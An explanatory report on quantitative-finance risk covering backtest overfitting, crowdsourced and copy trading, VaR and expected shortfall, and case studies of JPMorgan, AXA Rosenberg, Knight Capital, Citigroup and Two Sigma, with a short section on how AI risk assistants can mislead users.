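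Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) calculated in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* that, with five years of data, 45 independent attempts are enough for the best of several useless strategies to have an expected Sharpe ratio of 1 in the backtest. They also point out that investors can't tell how overfitted a backtest is, because analysts rarely report how many versions they tried. The same problem arises when a contributor tests 45 versions and submits only one, because the 44 discarded versions also count as attempts.

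If the number of trials is known, the platform can correct for it. The deflated Sharpe ratio, which David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed in 2014, is

Φ[ (SR − SR₀) √(*T* − 1) ÷ √(1 − skewness × SR + ¼ (kurtosis − 1) SR²) ]

SR is the measured Sharpe ratio per period, SR₀ is the best Sharpe ratio expected from luck alone, *T* is the number of returns, and Φ converts the result into a probability. The denominator adjusts for returns that don't follow a bell curve. A strategy that usually earns a little and occasionally loses a lot has negative skewness, which moves its score closer to 50%.

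A strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.0 over four years scores more than 99.99% on the formula if it was the only one tried (with SR₀ at zero), but about 77% if it was the best of 1,000. The 77% is the confidence that the strategy's true Sharpe ratio exceeds 1.6, a much harder test than whether it has some skill. Luck alone would lift the best of 1,000 useless strategies to 2.0 only about 3% of the time. A platform that requires a deflated score of 95% will therefore reject some good strategies.

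The simpler remedy is holdout data, which the author doesn't use while building the strategy. It works properly only once, because an author who checks the holdout, changes the strategy and checks again has started fitting the strategy to it. Numerai's validation data is public, and the company warns that results on it are easy to overfit. It recommends watching live scores for a while before staking much.

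### What happened to 888 algorithms

Quantopian could measure how well backtests predicted later performance because users wrote and tested their algorithms on its website. *All that glitters is not gold* (2016), by Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, compared the backtests of 888 algorithms with at least six months of performance after each algorithm was finished. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance.

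Much of that result could be noise, because a Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4. If the algorithms' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5 and every author had run a single honest four-year backtest, the backtests would still explain only about 6% of the variation in six-month Sharpe ratios. Better evidence of overfitting is the study's finding that the more backtests an author had run, the further later performance fell short of the backtest.

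Some other features of the backtests predicted later performance better, including volatility, maximum drawdown and whether the algorithm hedged its positions. A machine-learning model that combined many such features explained 17% of the variation in later performance among algorithms that were not in its training data, which is a big improvement but still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

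Quantopian required at least six months of new data before it would fund an algorithm, a number that Wiecki, its lead data scientist, called "rather arbitrary". Six months is long enough to catch the worst cases. A contributor wrote in *Avoiding Overfit Bias*, a post on Quantopian's forum, that algorithms with excellent backtests usually failed so abruptly on new data that gradual decay couldn't be the cause. But six months is too short to separate good strategies from mediocre ones. Over that time, about 24% of useless strategies will show a Sharpe ratio above 1, and the same share of strategies with a true ratio of 1 will show a ratio below zero.

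Professionals have the same problem. Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2018) summarises a study by Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez of 215 strategies that investment banks designed and sold. The median Sharpe ratio fell by 73% between the backtest and live trading. The fall was more than 30 percentage points larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest, which fits the theory, since a complex strategy has more settings to adjust.

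Later work on Quantiacs suggests that overfitting isn't the only reason contributors fail. In *Machine Traders, Human Behavior, and Model (Mis)Specification*, Guecioueur (2023) studied a dozen futures contests in which everyone had the same data and nobody could interfere once trading began. In many contests, the median contributor had a negative Sharpe ratio on new data. The top tenth of contributors did well in every contest, but the top tenth of any large group will look good over a short period.

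Guecioueur compared the same people across contests and found that their later algorithms did better. Beginners' algorithms traded on familiar economic figures, such as unemployment, and made too little use of less familiar ones that predicted returns better. When Quantiacs nearly doubled the number of variables it offered, beginners did no better, but experienced contributors with the new data had Sharpe ratios more than 2 points higher than those of similar contributors without it.

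### Copying other traders

Copy-trading services such as eToro and ZuluTrade let customers choose which traders to copy. Suppose a customer uses $1,000 to copy a trader who has $50,000. When the trader spends $5,000 on a stock, the software spends $100 of the customer's money on it, usually a moment later and perhaps at a slightly worse price.

Customers can typically sort traders by recent return, which favours those who take the most risk. Suppose a platform has 1,000 cautious traders with a volatility of 10% a year and 1,000 aggressive ones with 40%, all without skill and with average returns of zero. About 23 of the aggressive traders will gain more than 80% in a year. A cautious trader would need a result eight standard deviations above average to match them, so aggressive traders fill the top of the list. About as many aggressive traders will lose more than 80%, but customers are unlikely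 to scroll down far enough to see them.

José Apesteguia, Jörg Oechssler and Simon Weidenholzer tested how copying other traders affects risk-taking in *Copy Trading* (2020), a laboratory experiment with a simulated asset market. Some participants only made their own choices, some could also see how well others had done, and some could copy them with a click. Seeing others' success made people take significantly more risk, and a copy button increased it further. The researchers decided who got the button, whereas people who like risk may be more likely to sign up for a real service, so comparing its customers with non-customers wouldn't show what copying does. The experiment can't show how large the effect is when people invest their savings.

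Being copied may affect traders too. Matthias Pelster and Annette Hofmann, in *About the Fear of Reputational Loss* (2018), found that traders with followers were more prone to sell winning positions and hold on to losing ones. This habit fills a trader's record with profitable completed trades while the losses stay in open positions. The value of the whole account, including open positions, is therefore a better guide to whom to copy than the share of trades that made money.

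### Does a crowd diversify?

The case for using a crowd is that different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when the platform averages their forecasts. How well this works depends on how similar the mistakes are. If the errors of any two contributors have a correlation of *ρ*, then *N* equally good forecasts are worth

*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand contributors are worth about ten independent forecasters. At 0.2 they are worth five, and at 0.4 only two and a half. Recruiting another thousand people makes almost no difference, whereas lowering the correlation helps a lot.

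The Quantiacs contests provide some evidence that contributors' algorithms are diverse. Although contributors had identical data and goals, the average correlation between two contributors' daily trading volumes was below 0.4 in every contest. But volume measures when and how much the algorithms traded, not whether they bought or sold. Two algorithms could trade on different days and still hold much the same positions when the market falls.

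Numerai's *NumerCon 2026* claims that the Meta Model still outperforms any single model built by the company's staff, as averaging should ensure. Numerai also runs a second tournament, Signals, in which different contributors bring their own data. This should produce different forecasts, but Numerai's *Signals Alpha, MPC, and Turnover* explains a change to the scoring by saying that the combined Signals forecast added nothing to the main Meta Model and the company's internal models.

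Contributors now use more of the same data and tools than they used to. Numerai's newest main dataset has the same base as the one for Signals. Numerai's starter code uses the free program LightGBM, and so do nine of the ten components in Noptus' *Numerai Weekly Champion v4* (2026), a model that one contributor has published for others to build on. That model also takes the forecasts of eight Numerai benchmark models as inputs. Numerai also gives every contributor features that its language model extracts from news articles, so if the language model makes errors on a type of story, thousands of contributors may have the same errors in their data.

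AI assistants could increase the correlation further. Numerai (2026) promotes tools that let AI agents run the whole research process, and Hedgeweek reports more than 100,000 sessions on the interface that agents use to build models and submit predictions. That figure doesn't measure how similar the models are, but people who ask the same few AI models for a good approach to the same dataset will probably get similar answers. Firms that have never shared a platform can end up in the same trades for much the same reason.

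The scoring rule, however, encourages contributors to submit different forecasts. If everyone submits the same one, NMMC falls to zero and contributors earn only the NCORR part of the reward. But the rule can only reward differences that appear during the scoring period. Two models may disagree on most ordinary days and still both heavily favor shares that everyone tries to sell in a panic.

### What the risk manager cannot see

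A risk manager can read an in-house model's code, look up its test history and question its author. When the author is anonymous, the risk manager may not know whether fifty models come from fifty people or one, or whether the author has a personal position in a share that the model recommends. If the code is private, nobody at the platform can tell which outside data the model needs, or what it will do when that data stops arriving. The platform still has the same legal duties when an outsider has written the model.

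The portfolio can also change when a contributor fails to submit predictions. In the earlier example with stakes of 60, 30 and 10 NMR, suppose a computer crash keeps the contributor with the largest stake from submitting one day, and the platform leaves that model out. The share's combined rank drops from 0.71 to 0.43, turning a likely purchase into a likely sale. With thousands of models, the change would normally be tiny unless a few contributors held most of the stake. A risk manager therefore needs to know how concentrated the stakes are, even if the contributors stay anonymous.

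Staking discourages careless and spam submissions because they cost their authors money. It does less to prevent honest overconfidence, and contributors can lose no more than their stake, even if the fund loses more. The stake's value also depends on the token's price, which rose more than 40% after Numerai's funding round in late 2025, according to *NMR token Soars as Numerai Raises $30M at $500M Valuation*. A similar fall would reduce the dollar penalty for bad forecasts, whatever the size of the fund.

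Live testing prevents hindsight from influencing the results, since no one can overfit to returns that haven't happened yet. But it covers only the conditions that occur during the test, so a year of live testing in calm markets doesn't show how a model performs in a crash.

The operator's limits are the most dependable of these protections because they restrict positions in the same way whether the model behind them is good, faulty or fraudulent. A platform can cap the weight of any one contributor, the size of any holding and the exposure to any sector. Caps on individual holdings don't prevent large losses when many small positions fall together, so someone still has to estimate how much the whole portfolio could lose.

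Copy-trading customers have to set such limits themselves. Some services let them choose a loss at which copying stops and the software sells everything. This works like a stop order, so in a fast market the customer may lose considerably more than the amount they chose.

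## What do portfolio risk platforms tell human managers, and when are they wrong?

Large investors use risk platforms mostly to estimate how much a whole portfolio could lose. The best known is Aladdin, which the fund manager BlackRock uses and sells to other fund managers, insurers, pension funds and banks. MSCI, a company better known for its share indexes, sells competing risk models.

### From positions to a risk estimate

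The platform first collects positions from every desk and broker. If a data feed leaves out one side of a hedge, the platform overstates the risk, and somebody will probably complain. If the feed leaves out an unhedged position, the platform understates the risk, and there may be no complaint.

Next, the platform values each position. For a large company's shares, it can use the latest trade. But most positions on Aladdin are bonds and similar investments, according to BlackRock's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for 2025. When a bond hasn't traded recently, someone has to estimate its price from the prices of similar bonds. If that estimate changes only once a month, it barely moves from day to day, which makes the bond look safer than it is.

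The platform then needs to know how the investments move together. For 3,000 shares there are about 4.5 million variances and covariances to estimate, while two years of daily prices provide only about 1.5 million returns. Risk models get around this by explaining returns with a much smaller number of common factors, such as industries, countries and interest rates:

*r* = *Xf* + *u*

Here *r* is the list of returns, *X* holds each investment's exposure to each factor, *f* is the list of factor returns, and *u* is the part of each return that is specific to one investment. If *F* is the table of factor variances and covariances and *D* the table of specific variances, a portfolio with weights *w* has a variance of

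*w*ᵀ*XFX*ᵀ*w* + *w*ᵀ*Dw*

With 70 factors, *F* has about 2,500 numbers to estimate and *D* has 3,000. The first term is the risk the holdings share. The second term shrinks as the fund spreads its money over more companies, because the model assumes the specific parts are independent. That assumption fails if, say, 20 of the companies buy from the same supplier and no factor represents it. MSCI describes a tension between modelling few sources of risk, which makes forecasting easier, and modelling everything that could move the portfolio.

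### VaR, expected shortfall and stress tests

Value at risk, or VaR, is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. If *L* is the loss and *α* the confidence level, it is the number for which

P(*L* > VaR) = 1 − *α*

If returns follow a bell curve and average zero, VaR is *z* × *σ*, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the portfolio's gains and losses in dollars. The multiplier *z* is 1.645 at 95% confidence and 2.326 at 99%.

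Historical simulation estimates VaR without assuming that returns follow a bell curve. The platform applies each past day's price moves to today's positions and sorts the resulting losses. With 500 days of data, the 99% VaR is roughly the fifth-worst loss. JPMorgan's main VaR measure in 2012 used the previous 264 trading days and averaged the 33 worst losses, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The bank treated this average as a 95% VaR. Those 33 days are an eighth of the total, and on a bell curve the average loss in the worst eighth of days is 1.65 standard deviations, almost exactly the 95% VaR.

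VaR is easy to mistake for a worst case. Losses should exceed a one-day 99% VaR on two or three days a year, and VaR doesn't indicate by how much. Expected shortfall is the average loss on those bad days:

ES = E[*L* | *L* ≥ VaR]

For a normal distribution, expected shortfall is *σφ*(*z*) ÷ (1 − *α*), where *φ* is the height of the standard normal curve. At 99% confidence, it is 2.67 standard deviations, only 15% more than VaR.

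The two measures can differ far more when losses are rare and large. Suppose a position earns a little on most days and has a 0.5% chance of losing $10 million on any given day. Its one-day 99% VaR is zero or less, because the chance of the loss is below 1%, while its expected shortfall is about $5 million. With three such positions, independent of one another, the chance of at least one loss on a given day is about 1.5%, so their combined VaR is roughly $10 million. A risk manager who added up the three separate VaRs would get zero or less.

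Checking a VaR model against results takes a long time. In a year of 250 trading days, losses should exceed an accurate 99% VaR on about 2.5 days. A model that understates risk enough to double that rate still has a 44% chance of four or fewer such days in a year.

A stress test calculates a portfolio's loss in a chosen scenario but doesn't estimate how likely that scenario is. The platform revalues every position at the scenario's prices and subtracts the total from the portfolio's current value. The scenario can repeat a past crisis or be hypothetical, and the test is useful only if someone chooses a scenario that would hurt this particular portfolio.

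The platform compares all these figures with the firm's limits and lists the breaches.

### A hedge that stops working

A trader buys $10 million of one share and sells short $10 million of another, betting that the first will do better. Each share has a volatility of 1% a day, so each side of the trade has a standard deviation of $100,000. For the whole book, with a correlation of *ρ* between the two shares, it is

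$100,000 × √(2 − 2*ρ*)

At a correlation of 0.9 this is about $44,700, and multiplying by 2.326 gives a one-day 99% VaR of about $104,000.

| Correlation | One-day 99% VaR | 99% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | $74,000 | $84,000 |
| 0.9 | $104,000 | $119,000 |
| 0.8 | $147,000 | $169,000 |
| 0.5 | $233,000 | $267,000 |
| 0 | $329,000 | $377,000 |
| −0.5 | $403,000 | $462,000 |

If the correlation drops from 0.9 to zero, VaR more than triples because the hedge no longer works, even though the trader's positions and each share's volatility haven't changed. The estimate is also most sensitive to changes in correlation for the books that look best hedged. A drop from 0.9 to 0.8 raises VaR by 41%, whereas a drop from 0.1 to zero raises it by only about 5%.

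The platform's reported VaR will be slow to reflect a change in correlation. Suppose the platform weights the last 250 days equally and the true correlation falls to zero overnight. After 20 trading days, the estimated correlation is still about 0.83 and the reported VaR is $136,000, less than half the true figure. Many platforms give recent days more weight. If the newest day gets 6% of the weight and each earlier day gets a little less than the day after it, the reported VaR reaches about $283,000 in the same 20 days. But this faster estimate depends mostly on the past month or so, and it jumps around even when the true risk hasn't changed.

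A VaR limit can increase risk by allowing larger long and short positions when the estimated correlation is high. With a limit of $330,000 and a correlation of 0.9, the trader could hold almost $32 million on each side. If the correlation then fell to zero, VaR would be over $1 million. A stress test in which the first share falls 3% and the second rises 3% shows a $600,000 loss on the original $10 million positions, whatever the correlation was last year.

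### JPMorgan changes its model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office managed about $350 billion of the bank's excess deposits. Its London traders also held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, which work much like insurance against borrowers defaulting. In 2012 the portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion, in what the press called the "London Whale" trades.

The office had a VaR limit of $95 million, and the whole bank had one of $125 million. On 16 January 2012 the traders' purchases pushed VaR above both. The bankwide breach lasted four days, and notices went to chief executive Jamie Dimon and other senior managers. The bank raised the bankwide limit to $140 million until the end of the month rather than telling the traders to cut their positions. It expected to have a new VaR model for the office by then. Dimon and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, both replied "I approve" to the email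 asking for the increase. Dimon told investigators that such a decision normally took him seconds, because he relied on his risk staff.

Patrick Hagan, an analyst who worked with the traders, designed the new model. He had never designed a VaR model before. The executive who oversaw the trading had asked for the model and pressed for quick approval. The bank's model reviewers found operational and mathematical problems but approved it on 30 January without waiting for fixes. JPMorgan also skipped its usual step of running a new model beside the old one for several months. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations later obtained the results of both models.

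| Chief Investment Office, 95% VaR | 27 January 2012 | 6 April 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | $132 million | $192 million |
| New model | $66 million | $68 million |

The new model halved the reported risk on its first day, and its figure then hardly moved while the old model's rose another 45%. The net face value of the derivatives grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March. Staff had recommended cutting the office's risk limit to $70 million when the model changed, but the bank didn't. The lower limit would have left the traders much less room, though the new model's figure on 6 April would still have been just under it.

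The traders had some evidence against the old model. Hagan told investigators that losses should have exceeded the bank's 95% VaR on about 5 days in 100, yet had not done so once in the previous year. If the model had been accurate and the days independent, the chance of that would have been about three in a million, so it probably did overstate risk in normal conditions. But a measure that is always too high can still show that risk is rising, and Ina Drew, who ran the office, conceded to investigators that the steep rise in VaR in January should have given managers pause.

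The new model also contained mistakes. Hagan entered data into spreadsheets by hand, often for hours a day. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new values instead of their average. If a rate rose from 2.0% to 2.2%, the spreadsheet would have given 4.8% instead of 9.5%. According to the bank's internal review, the mistake probably halved the volatility estimate. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) treated the case as a lesson about spreadsheets, which seems too narrow. A correct formula would have made the new VaR higher, but the bank would still have let a trading desk replace the measure that was restraining it.

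Another measure, the bank's comprehensive risk measure, pointed to a large potential loss. It estimated the loss over a year of severe market stress, at 99% confidence. For this book it rose from about $2 billion in early January to $6.3 billion on 22 February, although technical problems delayed the result until March. Peter Weiland, the office's senior market risk officer, wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage". The head of the bank's model group replied that the model had not changed and that $33 billion of new positions explained the increase. The final loss was close to $6.3 billion, which is partly a coincidence because the traders kept adding positions in late March, but the estimate was clearly the right order of magnitude.

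The lower VaR gave the traders room to buy more, and senior managers stopped getting breach notices about the office. Weiland saw his job as describing risk, not challenging trades. The bank's main regulator received copies of emails about the new model but asked no questions. Investors couldn't see the underlying trend because the bank's April filing left out the change of model. JPMorgan went back to the old model in May.

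MSCI distinguished between using VaR to inform managers and using it to control traders. The new model gave managers no warning, and its use as a control may have encouraged traders to take risks that it didn't measure. Drew called one day's loss an eight-standard-deviation event. Project Finance International's *JPMorgan flaws should ring alarms everywhere* pointed out that, on a bell curve, such a loss should happen once in several trillion years. It is much more likely that the standard deviation was wrong.

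### The error in AXA Rosenberg's code

Many people at JPMorgan knew about the change to its model, but almost nobody at AXA Rosenberg, a California fund manager, knew that the firm's model had stopped working.

AXA Rosenberg chose its clients' shares largely by computer. One program forecast returns, a risk model estimated risks that stocks have in common, such as those of an industry or country, and an optimizer balanced the two to pick a portfolio. The SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011) traces the failure to April 2007, when the firm introduced a new risk model. Some parts of the model sent their results as decimals and others as percentages, and the optimizer's code failed to convert them to the same scale. Insurance Journal's *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million* (2011) describes court papers that put the error in January.

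Suppose, for example, that a fund holds equal amounts of 100 oil companies. The oil industry has a volatility of 20% a year, and each company adds 30% of its own. The companies' own movements mostly cancel out, leaving 3%, so the portfolio's volatility is √(20² + 3²), or about 20.2%. If the optimizer receives the industry figure as 0.20 but reads it as 0.20%, the calculation becomes √(0.2² + 3²), or about 3.0%. A portfolio made up entirely of oil companies then looks very well diversified.

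The firm had tested the new risk model and run simulations, but nobody independently checked the code that connected it to the optimizer. The optimizer read the model's correct estimates incorrectly, so testing the risk model alone could not have revealed the error. It would have been better to calculate the risk of one portfolio in both programs and compare the results.

An employee found the error in June 2009 and proposed fixing it immediately. The firm's co-founder, Barr Rosenberg, told staff to keep quiet about it and leave it alone for the time being, according to the SEC (2011). Rosenberg was a pioneer of factor models who had earlier founded Barra, the risk-model company that MSCI now owns. The firm corrected the code between September and November 2009 but did not tell clients until April 2010, after SEC examiners had arrived at its offices. The error affected 608 of the firm's 1,421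 client portfolios and cost them $216.8 million.

Clients complained that their portfolios were too concentrated in certain industries, as one would expect from an optimizer that ignores industry risk. The firm blamed market volatility, which was believable so soon after the 2008 crisis. When a director asked about the model's poor performance, Rosenberg claimed he knew of no significant mistakes in it. The investment committee approved the correction in September, but some members didn't know that it was a correction. When the firm finally wrote to clients, it told them that common risks had been "significantly underrepresented", as IEEE Spectrum's *The $242 Million Software Error* reports, although the SEC found that the error had effectively removed them from the model.

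The firm repaid the losses and paid a $25 million penalty. It later settled a lawsuit for another $65 million. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the industry.

### Many managers on one platform

AXA Rosenberg's error stayed inside one firm, but many competing firms use Aladdin. They manage $25 trillion with it, according to a press release published by Zawya, *BlackRock partners with AWS to deliver Aladdin on secure, scalable cloud infrastructure*. That total presumably includes BlackRock's own funds, which held $14.0 trillion at the end of 2025 and $15.3 trillion by the middle of 2026 (InvestmentNews, *BlackRock rides to record $15.3 trillion in assets*). BlackRock's technology and subscription revenue, most of it from Aladdin, was $2.0 billion in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 it was $67 million higher than a year earlier, according to Private Banker International.

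It is hard to tell how fast Aladdin has grown. Markets Media's *BlackRock Pushes Aladdin* (2017) reported $18 trillion for more than 85 fund managers. Finadium's *FT*, a summary of an older Financial Times report, gave $21.6 trillion for only a third of Aladdin's 240 clients. If the $21.6 trillion and the $25 trillion are both right, they must measure different things. Neither measures how much money anyone moves because of Aladdin's risk estimates.

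The Financial Times report raised the worry that shared models make managers act alike. It is easy to see how this could happen. A manager with a VaR limit can hold at most

limit ÷ (*z* × volatility)

so when estimated volatility doubles, everyone who is at the limit has to sell half their position or ask for an exception. Managers who share the estimate would do this at the same time and push prices down together. Many quantitative funds lost money in August 2007 when others sold similar positions.

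The usual reply is that clients choose their own assumptions, limits and trades. In the legal notice in *Cash Management*, BlackRock tells users not to treat the technology as investment advice, but a disclaimer written to protect the company is poor evidence of how people behave. There are better reasons to doubt the strong version of the worry. An insurer that plans to hold its bonds until they mature has little reason to sell when a one-day VaR doubles. Breaking up Aladdin also wouldn't help much, because ten separate platforms would estimate volatility from much the same price history and give similar warnings to managers with similar limits.

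Errors in shared data or code are more of a concern. A client can change a volatility assumption, but probably won't recheck the maturity date of every bond. If the platform has the wrong date, every client that owns the bond gets a wrong risk figure. But more users also means more people who might spot the mistake, and BlackRock has a strong reason to fix it because it manages its own funds on the platform. AXA Rosenberg's clients couldn't inspect the code and had nobody to compare results with.

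### Assistants that answer questions about risk

BlackRock has added AI assistants to these products. One of them, eFront Copilot, was launched in 2023 for private investments such as infrastructure and unlisted companies. According to Microsoft, it gives users quick access to risk and performance figures. eFront, the BlackRock-owned company that makes it, describes it as useful to everyone from analysts to chief investment officers, including people who didn't use the platform before.

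BlackRock's Auto Commentary, a tool on its Aladdin Wealth platform, writes text that financial advisers can use with their clients (*Aladdin Wealth Launches AI-Enabled Commentary Tool for Wealth Advisors*, 2025). Morgan Stanley was the first firm to adopt it, according to InvestmentNews' *BlackRock debuts AI-powered commentary tool for advisors* (2025). The tool's three inputs are the platform's risk analytics, the advisory firm's market outlook, and the client's holdings and preferences (BlackRock, *The AI-Enabled Advisor*).

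So far, the assistants mainly retrieve, explain and draft. BlackRock's *Entering the Copilot Era* describes copilots as interfaces that answer questions and "inform actions", which leaves the action to the user. That may change, since Microsoft expects agents to carry out approved actions for users over time. Trading tools are also becoming easier to reach from risk platforms. In September 2026, Adroit Trading Technologies (2026) announced a partnership that lets shared clients use its execution tools from within Aladdin.

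These assistants can introduce errors even when the platform's numbers are right. How often they do is an open question, but the hedged book and JPMorgan's VaR show where to check for these errors.

A summary can leave out the period and confidence level of a VaR figure. If daily returns are independent and follow a bell curve, a one-day 95% VaR of $10 million corresponds to a ten-day 99% VaR of about $45 million, so a reader who sees only "VaR of $10 million" could misjudge the risk by a factor of more than four.

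An assistant can also answer a slightly different question from the one the user meant. If someone asks how much the trader has invested in the two shares, the net answer is zero and the gross answer is $20 million. Someone worried about the hedge failing needs the gross figure. A user may also ask for the total VaR of two desks that each hold one side of the trade. Each desk has a VaR of about $233,000, and an assistant that adds them will report $465,000. The correct figure at a correlation of 0.9 is $104,000.

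Explanations are harder to check than numbers. On 30 January 2012, an AI assistant could have correctly written that the Chief Investment Office's VaR had fallen by half and was back within its limit. Most readers would have concluded that the traders had cut their positions, but VaR had fallen because the model used to calculate it had changed. An assistant without data on that change couldn't have given the real reason, and language models often supply a plausible reason when they lack the right one.

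A human analyst can make all of these mistakes too, but an analyst who compiled the figures often knows which prices are old and which model is new, and a manager can ask. The assistants give risk figures to people who never worked with the original report, and people tend to trust automated output. With Auto Commentary, those people include an adviser's clients, who usually can't look up the figures because they have no access to the platform.

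## How have single firms' systems failed, and which automatic limits would have stopped them?

People had months to notice a wrong number at JPMorgan and AXA Rosenberg, but they may have only minutes when a program that sends orders goes wrong, so firms depend on automatic limits to stop it. Regulators' findings against Knight Capital, Citigroup and Two Sigma are detailed enough to work out which limits would have helped.

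### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about 10% of trading in American listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, took in parent orders from Knight's other systems and split them into child orders for the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces Knight's failure to Power Peg, code in SMARS that Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in SMARS and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

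In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders, due to start on 1 August. Knight's developers wrote new code to replace Power Peg but reused its old flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July, Knight copied the new code onto SMARS's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. As a result, the flag switched on the new retail code on seven servers but still switched on Power Peg on the eighth.

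At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, a Knight system began sending emails that referred to SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Staff had received 97 by the 9:30 market open. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the open, flagged orders that reached the eighth server triggered Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it received no count of the shares already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but didn't send this information to SMARS.

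Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that included trades Knight's systems couldn't match to an order. The technology team looked for the cause while SMARS went on trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. That made things worse, because flagged orders now set off Power Peg on those servers too.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 small retail orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and short positions of $3.15 billion in the other 74, and it lost more than $460 million on them. In 37 of the stocks, Knight did over half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first under a 2010 rule on brokers' access to markets.

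Knight's most obvious missing control was a comparison between the orders leaving SMARS and the orders entering it. Each customer order led to almost 19,000 trades on average, which a simple running total would have exposed almost at once. A limit on the size of a single order would have done nothing, because the average trade was for only about 100 shares.

Knight already had another suitable limit. The account that collected the unmatched trades had a gross position limit of $2 million (long and short positions added together), but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions grew by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped the trading in about a second. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its final positions. The same percentage loss on $2 million would have been $140,000.

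Knight could have found the gap after a smaller accident ten months earlier. In October 2011, it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its desks was still using data from a weekend test when trading began on Monday. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

### Citigroup, 2022

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge part of a client's trade. The tool that normally helped build such a basket of shares wasn't working, so at 8:54 the trader typed the order straight into the desk's order management system. The system accepted either a dollar value or a number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444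 billion, spread over 349 companies in 13 countries.

The trader checked the total, but in the one field that was wrong. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), this field multiplied the number of units by the index's last closing price. The data feed for that price was down, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, about what the trader expected to see.

At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks and brokers, 65 of these were hard blocks, which cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion. The rest were soft blocks, and a single button overrode them all. One soft block covered any basket above $100 million, but it also relied on the missing index price, so its message at the bottom of the list gave no total.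 A final confirmation box showed the correct amount still in the basket, $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected on entry to the execution system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

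The execution system began selling at 8:56:40, using an algorithm that would have spread the sales over the rest of the day. Within five minutes, an index of European shares outside Britain was down just over 4% from its previous close. Two monitoring teams received alerts, but neither told the trader. At 9:07 the trader looked at a risk screen, expecting a position of about +$1.1 billion, and saw that it was −$800 million and falling fast. Cancelling the basket took several attempts, and the selling didn't stop until 9:10:30. By then the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares. If the pace was steady, it sold about $350 million of that after the trader looked at the screen.

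Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The Bank of England put the two regulators' combined fines at £61.6 million.

A hard block on the value of a whole basket would have prevented all this. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the accident, but the bank did not extend it to London until eleven days afterward. It also cut the hard block on each order within a basket from $2 billion to $250 million. That change alone would not have been enough, because 291 orders of just under $250 million each would still add up to almost $73 billion.

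Another control was in place but too loose. It suspended trading in a share once the price had moved 15% from its level when the order arrived. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% in March 2020 because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it for the next two years. On the day, the control suspended eight orders.

The Prudential Regulation Authority had already criticised Citigroup's controls in 2019, 2020 and 2021, and the bank's internal auditors had warned in August 2020 that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate. The regulator also found that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time and never followed an order through all of them.

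### Two Sigma, 2019–2023

Two Sigma is a New York hedge fund manager that trades largely by computer. Its case, which the SEC settled in January 2025, concerned weak control over who could change its trading models, rather than a burst of orders or an accident. The models forecast returns, and many employees could change their settings in a database, even for models already trading clients' money. By March 2019, people at the firm had recognised this weakness and understood that it could hurt clients, but the firm didn't deal with it until August 2023.

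From November 2021, one of the firm's modellers changed the settings of 14 live models without authorisation. The settings affected how much a model's forecasts differed from those of models the firm already used, so a model meant to add something new could instead repeat bets already in the portfolio. US prosecutors later charged the modeller with fraud, alleging that the modeller made the changes to increase their own pay.

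Some funds gained more than $400 million from the changes, while others lost about $165 million. Two Sigma repaid the losses and paid a $90 million penalty, which also covered a separate breach of whistleblower rules.

Every order from the altered models could have passed every check on size and price. The missing control was separation of duties, which here means that the person who builds a model can't change the live version without someone else's approval. A nightly program that compared the live settings with the approved ones could also have reported the first change within a day instead of 21 months later, provided that the modeller couldn't edit the approved list too.

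### What each limit can stop

The table shows how the main controls would have performed in the three cases if each had been a hard block with a sensible threshold.

| Control | Knight | Citigroup | Two Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum order size or value | No | Yes, if it covered the whole basket | No |
| Price collar | In part | In part | No |
| Message-rate limit | Perhaps | In part | No |
| Gross position limit | Yes, in about a second | Yes, after some selling | No |
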